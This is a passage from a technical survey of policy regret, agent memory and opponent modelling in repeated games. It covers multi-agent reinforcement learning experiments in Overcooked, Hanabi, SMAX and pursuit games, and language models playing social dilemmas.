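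That is true only if the follower doesn't plan ahead. Suppose the rival has the same payoffs as the owner, discounts each week's takings to 99% of the previous week's, and best responds to the owner's announced plan. The owner will charge a high price in week eleven if the town is busy. If the owner also plans to charge high in week twelve when the town is busy, a busy town that week is worth 10 to the rival, who charges low in week eleven to attract people (a total of 13.93, against 10.99 for charging high). If the owner plans to charge low in week twelve, a busy town is worth only 5, and the rival charges high in week eleven (10.50, against 10.47 for charging low). The rival's week-eleven price depends on the owner's plan for week twelve, even though the owner's week-eleven price is the same in both plans. The positive results therefore don't cover best-responding followers in general,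 although they do if the game has one step or if the follower can't influence the state.

The restriction to deterministic Markov policies leaves out two things a leader could use.

Policy regret measured against deterministic policies leaves out the gains from randomising. Suppose the learner earns 1 for matching the opponent's action, and the opponent sees the learner's policy and tries not to match. Every deterministic policy earns 0, so a learner who earns nothing has no policy regret, even though choosing between two actions by tossing a coin would earn 1/2 on average.

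Regret measured only against Markov policies leaves out what the learner could gain from memory. Suppose an episode is ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and the opponent best responds to the policy that the learner announces. A Markov policy can't respond to the opponent's past moves, so the opponent always defects and the learner earns at most 1 per round, or 10 in total. If the learner announces tit-for-tat, the opponent cooperates for nine rounds, which earn the learner 3 each, and defects in the last, which earns the learner 0, for a total of 27. A principal can also gain by committing to payments that depend on what happened earlier.

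*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) allows history-dependent policies and hidden states. It now requires the opponent to respond smoothly, meaning that after any history the opponent has seen, its response can change only in proportion to the change in the action it would expect from the learner at that step. This condition still excludes the follower in the example. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation both start by cooperating, so the condition would require the follower to respond to them in the same way in round one. But its best response is to cooperate with tit-for-tat and defect against unconditional cooperation.

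Arora's algorithm keeps each policy for up to 2, 4, 8 and so on episodes, discards m − 1 episodes after each change, and abandons a policy early if the data are inconsistent with the model that made it look good. Policy regret grows as √T, with a matching lower bound. The lower bound uses an opponent who always plays the same action, so it reflects the difficulty of learning the game, not the opponent's reactions. The upper bound does not contain d\*, but it assumes that the learner's observations are informative and that the probabilities of all courses of play are bounded away from zero. The explicit bounds for small games also require both players to use only a short window of the past, so the comparators in those games have only limited memory.

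### Opponents who are learning too

An opponent who runs a learning algorithm responds to the whole history of play, but usually slowly. Arora and colleagues show that if both players use stable algorithms with low external regret, both also have low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if replacing the last m actions in its input would barely change what it does. For example, Hedge with a learning rate of about 1/√T shifts its action probabilities by an amount of order 1/√T each round, so replacing m rounds shifts them by about m/√T. Over T rounds, this adds at most about m√T to the regret. With T = 1,000,000 and m = 10, the extra regret is around 1% per round.

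This result's counterfactual is limited because the learner switches to the comparator only m rounds ago. A learning opponent hardly reacts in ten rounds but may react completely in ten thousand. The game below is an example, with the learner's payoff listed first.

| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Learner plays 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Action 1 is better for the learner whatever the opponent does, so a learner with low external regret plays it almost always. An opponent using Hedge then learns to play 1, and the learner earns about 1 per round. If the learner had always played 2, the opponent would have learned to play 2, and the learner would have earned about 2 per round. Over a million rounds with a learning rate of 0.001, the opponent would have played 1 only about 700 times before adapting, which would have reduced the learner's total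 by about 1,400 out of 2 million. The learner who always plays 1 has no external regret and no policy regret with m = 10, but it earns about half of what it would have earned by always playing 2.

Arora and colleagues also describe what players with low policy regret converge to, which they call a policy equilibrium. This is a distribution over pairs of reaction rules, each of which maps the other player's recent actions to an action. Neither player can gain by switching to a constant action, given how the other's rule would react. Two players using tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma form a policy equilibrium in which both cooperate, since always defecting would earn 1 a round instead of 3. The only CCE of the one-shot game is mutual defection. Every CCE is the outcome of some policy equilibrium, so replacing external regret with policy regret adds outcomes, such as cooperation, but doesn't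 rule out mutual defection or any other CCE.

### Comparators that react as well

So far, the comparators in the repeated games have been constant actions. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of policy regret in which comparators can use the history and change over time, while opponents respond to everything they have seen. For two tit-for-tat players with our payoffs, the best deviation is to defect in the last round, so this regret is 2 however long they play, while their external regret grows by 2 every round.

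Such a strong benchmark is provably unattainable without restrictions, because a comparator that can change its action freely, or use the length of the history as a clock, overfits coin tosses just as history-dependent comparators do under external regret.

The opponent's memory causes a separate difficulty, even if it covers only one round. Suppose the opponent opens with one of two signals while the learner makes its first move. In round two, the opponent copies that move after one signal and does the reverse after the other. From then on, it repeats its own previous action. The learner's first move decides whether the opponent cooperates or defects forever, but the learner sees the signal only after making that move. The opponent can choose its signal so that it defects forever with probability at least 1/2. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the learner then earns at most 2.5 a round on average,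 while a comparator suited to the signal earns at least 3. A one-round memory can preserve the effect of an event indefinitely if it includes the opponent's own actions. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's definition of memory excludes this case, because their opponents react only to the learner's recent policies.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues require the influence of past events to fade exponentially. For one of their algorithms, with two players, the probability of an action can differ between any two histories by at most a factor of 8/7. An opponent who cooperates half the time after one history must cooperate between 44% and 56% of the time after every other history. This rules out tit-for-tat, their motivating example.

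Another algorithm allows stronger reactions. It treats the last few rounds as the state of a Markov game, and requires opponents to change their rules slowly and to play every action with some minimum probability after every history. A tit-for-tat player who makes the wrong move 10% of the time meets these conditions. Bringing regret down to ε per round takes at least on the order of Δ/ε⁴ rounds, where Δ is the total amount by which the opponents' rules and the comparator change. Halving ε therefore takes 16 times as many rounds, even if Δ stays the same.

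## Memory in trained agents

The theory shows when a best response needs memory, but not whether training will find that response. Most agents in current experiments are neural networks that play many episodes and adjust towards behaviour that earned more reward. Such an agent may leave memory unused because its task doesn't need it, or because training failed to teach the agent how to use it.

If a network with memory scores lower than a memoryless one, the problem is in the training, because the network could have learned to ignore its memory. A tie is ambiguous, since the task may not need memory or the network may not have learned to use it.

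### How a network carries the past

A feed-forward network computes its action probabilities from the current input alone, so it plays a stationary policy, or a Markov policy if the input includes the step number. The simplest way to add memory is to stack the last m observations into one input, which gives an m-memory policy.

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, which it updates with each new observation. Its policy can depend on the whole history, but only through this state. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a common design. A transformer instead reads a window of past observations, its context, and learns which of them matter for the current choice.

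Against the noisy types in the matching game, a recurrent network could play the best response by storing one number, how many more 1s than 2s the opponent has played. Training rewards only the final result, so the network has to learn to keep this count on its own. Some environments include a record of the past in every observation, which gives even a feed-forward network a kind of memory.

### A pool of co-players is a mixture

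When an agent trains with a co-player drawn from a pool in each episode and doesn't know which one it has met, the ideal result of training is a best response to the mixture of co-players in the pool. If that best response requires memory, a network that has memory and trains well will act as if it kept a posterior over co-player types, though nobody programs Bayes' rule into it. Researchers call this in-context inference, because the network's weights stay fixed while it infers the co-player's type.

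DeepMind's Melting Pot, a test suite from 2021, scored agents playing alongside co-players they had not met in training. In policy-space response oracles, designers build a pool of policies by repeatedly adding an approximate best response to a mixture of the policies already in it. *Simplex Neural Population Learning* (2022) used one network to respond to every mixture of such a pool, and treated the task as a range of Bayes-optimal problems.

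Some methods that train agents against a pool of opponents use policies without memory. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) trains feed-forward networks to control drones against a sampled opponent whose identity is hidden. Unless the drone's observations show what kind of opponent it faces, such a network can do no better than the best memoryless response to the mixture of opponents.

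### Identifying an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained GRUs on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Each learner played half its episodes against another learner and half against a random 1-memory policy, defined by five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learners were not told whom they faced.

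Against a random opponent, the ideal player counts how often the opponent cooperates after each outcome. If the opponent has cooperated k of the n times that it followed a given outcome, the best estimate of its probability of cooperating after that outcome is (k + 1)/(n + 2). All the player needs to know about the opponent is therefore the last outcome and eight counts, k and n for each of the four outcomes.

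Knowing how an opponent responds often leaves the best action unchanged. For example, an opponent might react only to the player's last move, cooperating with probability p after cooperation and q after defection. Cooperating lowers the player's payoff by 1 and raises the probability of receiving 2 in the next round by p − q, so it is worthwhile only if p − q > 1/2. If p and q are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, this holds for one opponent in eight. Always defecting then earns an average of 1 per round, compared with about 1.04 for a player who knows p and q from the start.

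Agents trained only against the random opponents moved to the best response within the episode when tested against particular fixed policies. When learners also played each other, two training methods both led to cooperation, over 10 runs each. Weis and colleagues then ran two controls, and both ended in mutual defection. In one, they removed the random opponents. In the other, they told each learner at the start either the random opponent's five probabilities or that it faced another learner.

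The second control is surprising because extra information can't hurt a player whose opponents stay the same, but here the other learner changes too. Weis and colleagues argue that an agent that adapts during play is open to extortion, as Press and Dyson's player Y was. They froze an adaptive agent and trained a newcomer against it, and the newcomer learned to extort it. When they trained two extortionists against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. With one of the training methods, some runs later fell back to defection, which they attribute to unstable training. There may also be a theoretical reason, since cooperation is not an equilibrium between two players who know they face each other and know which round is the last.

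The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can produce agents that identify their co-players, and that hiding identities can change the outcome of joint training. It does not measure how much memory helps, because it has no memoryless agent and both controls kept the GRU.

### The same kitchen with and without memory

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) compares recurrent and feed-forward agents in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soups in a shared kitchen. The agent chooses whether its partner prepares ingredients or serves. Partners work at different speeds on the two jobs, and the agent has to learn these speeds by watching. Across five kitchens, a GRU trained with varied partners earned more than a GRU trained with one partner, and more than a feed-forward network.

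In a harder version, the agents saw only the square they stood on, and partners differed in how often they acted at random. The GRU trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, the GRU trained with one partner 5.8, and the feed-forward network 1.08. Both GRUs have memory, so the gap between them is the benefit of varied training. The feed-forward score is harder to interpret, because an agent that sees only its own square needs memory to keep track of the kitchen, whoever its partner is.

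A simple linear model that predicted the partner's speeds from the GRU's hidden state did no better than chance at the start of an episode, but improved as play went on. When the agent could not influence its partner's job, the hidden state held much less information about the speeds. This fits the theory, in which identifying a type is useless if the best action is the same against every type.

A further test is more convincing because it measures behaviour, which information in the hidden state need not affect. Halfway through a 600-step episode, the researchers replaced a partner who was fast at one job with one who was fast at the other. Soup production recovered after the swap, and the agent moved the new partner to its faster job.

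### Acting on a guess

A popular shortcut for playing against an unknown opponent is to estimate its type and play the response trained for that type. Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues tested this shortcut in *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026), using a chase on a 25 by 25 grid where obstacles often hide an evader from two pursuers. They built nine evader policies, most of them trained against an earlier pursuer policy, and a pursuer response to each. In every episode the evader used one of the nine, and the pursuers could switch responses at every step.

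One selector classified the evader and played the matching response. Another, a recurrent network, was trained directly on reward. It earned 11.2% more than a classifier that had learned from its own games, and 19.8% more than one that had learned from games between fixed pairs of policies.

In theory, a response chosen only for the likeliest opponent type can win less often than one chosen with all the types in mind. Suppose one type has probability 0.4 and two others have probability 0.3 each. If the response to the likeliest type always beats that type and never beats the others, it wins 40% of games. Another response that wins 60% of the time against each type would do better.

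Kalanther and colleagues also blame training. Each response learned from situations it produced itself, so it may play badly after another response has been in charge. To support this, they revealed the true type partway through an episode and let the matching response take over from the classifier. The score fell as the reveal came later, eventually dropping below the reward-trained selector's. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the classifier plays until the reveal, so a very late reveal has to give roughly the classifier's own score, which was already below the selector's.

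### Benchmarks that don't need memory

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) usually model team tasks as Dec-POMDPs, in which teammates act on private observations. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper, *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, that agents often succeed on these tasks without inferring anything, by settling on conventions, which are habits that work only among agents who trained together.

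In the case study, four agents play a prediction game. Each chooses an action and predicts the others' actions, and all share a reward for correct predictions. Each agent sees its two neighbours' previous actions, except for "blind" agents, which see nothing. After training, the researchers replaced two of the four agents with simple programs that don't adapt.

| Agent | Score with training partners | Score with two partners replaced |
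|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Feed-forward | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Feed-forward, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Blind agents do nearly as well with their training partners because the team can settle on a pattern of actions that everyone can predict. This agrees with the theory that an agent does not need memory when its partners all follow one fixed, memoryless policy. The replacement partners act differently, and training did not prepare the agents for them.

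The researchers next trained agents from scratch with two of these programs as partners. Each program repeats an action for a set number of steps, then moves to the next, and starts at a random point in each episode. Recurrent agents learned to predict the programs, feed-forward agents did worse, and blind agents failed. The same networks therefore use memory when partners vary. A clock might have worked almost as well, because the programs change action at fixed steps. If the cycle lengths never vary, an agent that sees the step number and a neighbour's last action can predict the next one.

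Results on standard benchmarks were mixed. Recurrent agents clearly beat feed-forward ones on newer maps of SMAX, a simulated battle between small units. The two only tied in Hanabi, a card game in which players see every hand but their own. The observation included the whole discard pile, so players didn't have to remember it. Recurrent agents lost in MaBrax, where different agents control the parts of one robot, which suggests they were difficult to train.

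In a larger follow-up audit, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, the same group (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) compared recurrent and feed-forward agents in 37 scenarios, with 10 runs of each. Memory gave a significant gain in 16 scenarios (43%), which were all 15 in SMAX and a set of simple particle worlds combined, and one of five in MaBrax. It gave no significant gain in Hanabi or in any of 16 Overcooked kitchens. At the 5% significance level they used, chance alone would produce about two gains in 37 scenarios.

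In the older Overcooked kitchens, agents see everything and train with the partner they will later play with, so in theory they don't need memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues varied the partner in a version of the same game and found that memory helped. Whether a benchmark tests memory therefore depends on the co-players as well as on what information is hidden from the agents.

Tessera and colleagues caution that their results come from agents trained with two common methods, and that stronger methods might give different results. In Hanabi, they think the recurrent agents failed to exploit their memory. They also report that actions depended on history in all 37 scenarios, even where memory didn't raise the score. However, their threshold for dependence was lenient. They counted any estimate above the average from shuffled data, which would happen about half the time even if actions didn't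 depend on history, and they took the largest value across agents and training set-ups.

### An opponent model as a training aid

A module that tracks the opponent may help mainly by making learning easier. Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, separate this benefit from the value of the information during play. Two agents compete for food on a small grid and can see only nearby cells. A transformer reads a window of past observations and produces a map of where the opponent is probably heading, which a second network uses to choose moves. The agents without this module still get maps of the last known positions of the food and the opponent, so they have some memory too.

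In three of the four set-ups that used a basic one-step learning rule, some training runs collapsed without the module, but none collapsed with it. Petran and Edelkamp then blanked out the module's prediction after training. On the map with densely packed food, the advantage survived, so the module had mostly helped by stabilising training. On the sparser map, agents relied on the prediction during play, though less when they could see further. The advantage also disappeared against an opponent that chased the learner, whose destination is easy to predict.

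If the advantage survives when the map is blanked, that is strong evidence of a training benefit. Losing the advantage is harder to interpret, because the module's probabilities always add up to 1, so the second network had never received a blank map. Preliminary runs showed a clearer case of training difficulty. When the two networks started learning together, the early maps were noise, and the second network learned to ignore them and didn't recover.

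### Language models and long histories

Large language models receive history as text in their context, and a longer history can worsen their play. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, and varied the number of past rounds the players could see from 0 to 80. They tested seven open models, all much weaker than the strongest current ones. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time with two rounds of history and 20.6% with 80.

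When the researchers replaced the visible record with an equally long record of cooperation, much of the cooperation returned, so the record's length alone did not cause the drop. This result doesn't contradict the theory, because the experiment doesn't test either player's best response. The models were not trained to maximise reward in these games, and both players' histories grew together.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, separate inferring facts about an opponent from using them. Their models play a two-action matching game against programs with known rules for updating beliefs. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the probability of the opponent's next action. When the model was given the opponent's type and settings, training cut its mean squared error from 0.081 to 0.010. Always answering one half gives an error of 0.059. On new matches,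 the model's error was 0.012 with these details and 0.052 with only the history. Leaving the details out of half the training examples reduced the error on history alone to 0.034, compared with 0.049 after the same amount of training with the details always included. The larger GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 66.7% of decisions without the opponent's current belief and in 96.3% with it.

### Reading the opponent's policy

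An agent that can read its opponent's policy doesn't have to infer it. Neural networks are hard to read because their behaviour depends on millions of parameters, and very different parameters can produce the same behaviour. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore represents policies as computer programs. For each player in turn, a language model reads the other player's program, writes a response, and revises it using any errors and the results of test games.

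The method found the best joint outcome in three one-shot coordination games with three actions each. In a grid game where two agents must collect food together, average results swung widely from one revision to the next, and Lin and colleagues kept the best pair of programs found. The players in all four games want the same thing, so, unlike competitors, they have no reason to hide their programs from each other.

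An agent can also try to reconstruct an opponent's hidden program from its behaviour. In *RevengeBench* (2026), five language models wrote programs to beat fixed opponents in four games. The models won more often with a reconstruction of the opponent's code than with no information, and more often still with the true code. The models that did worst without information gained the most.

Reading a program doesn't always remove the need for history, since the program may draw its type at random or react to past moves.
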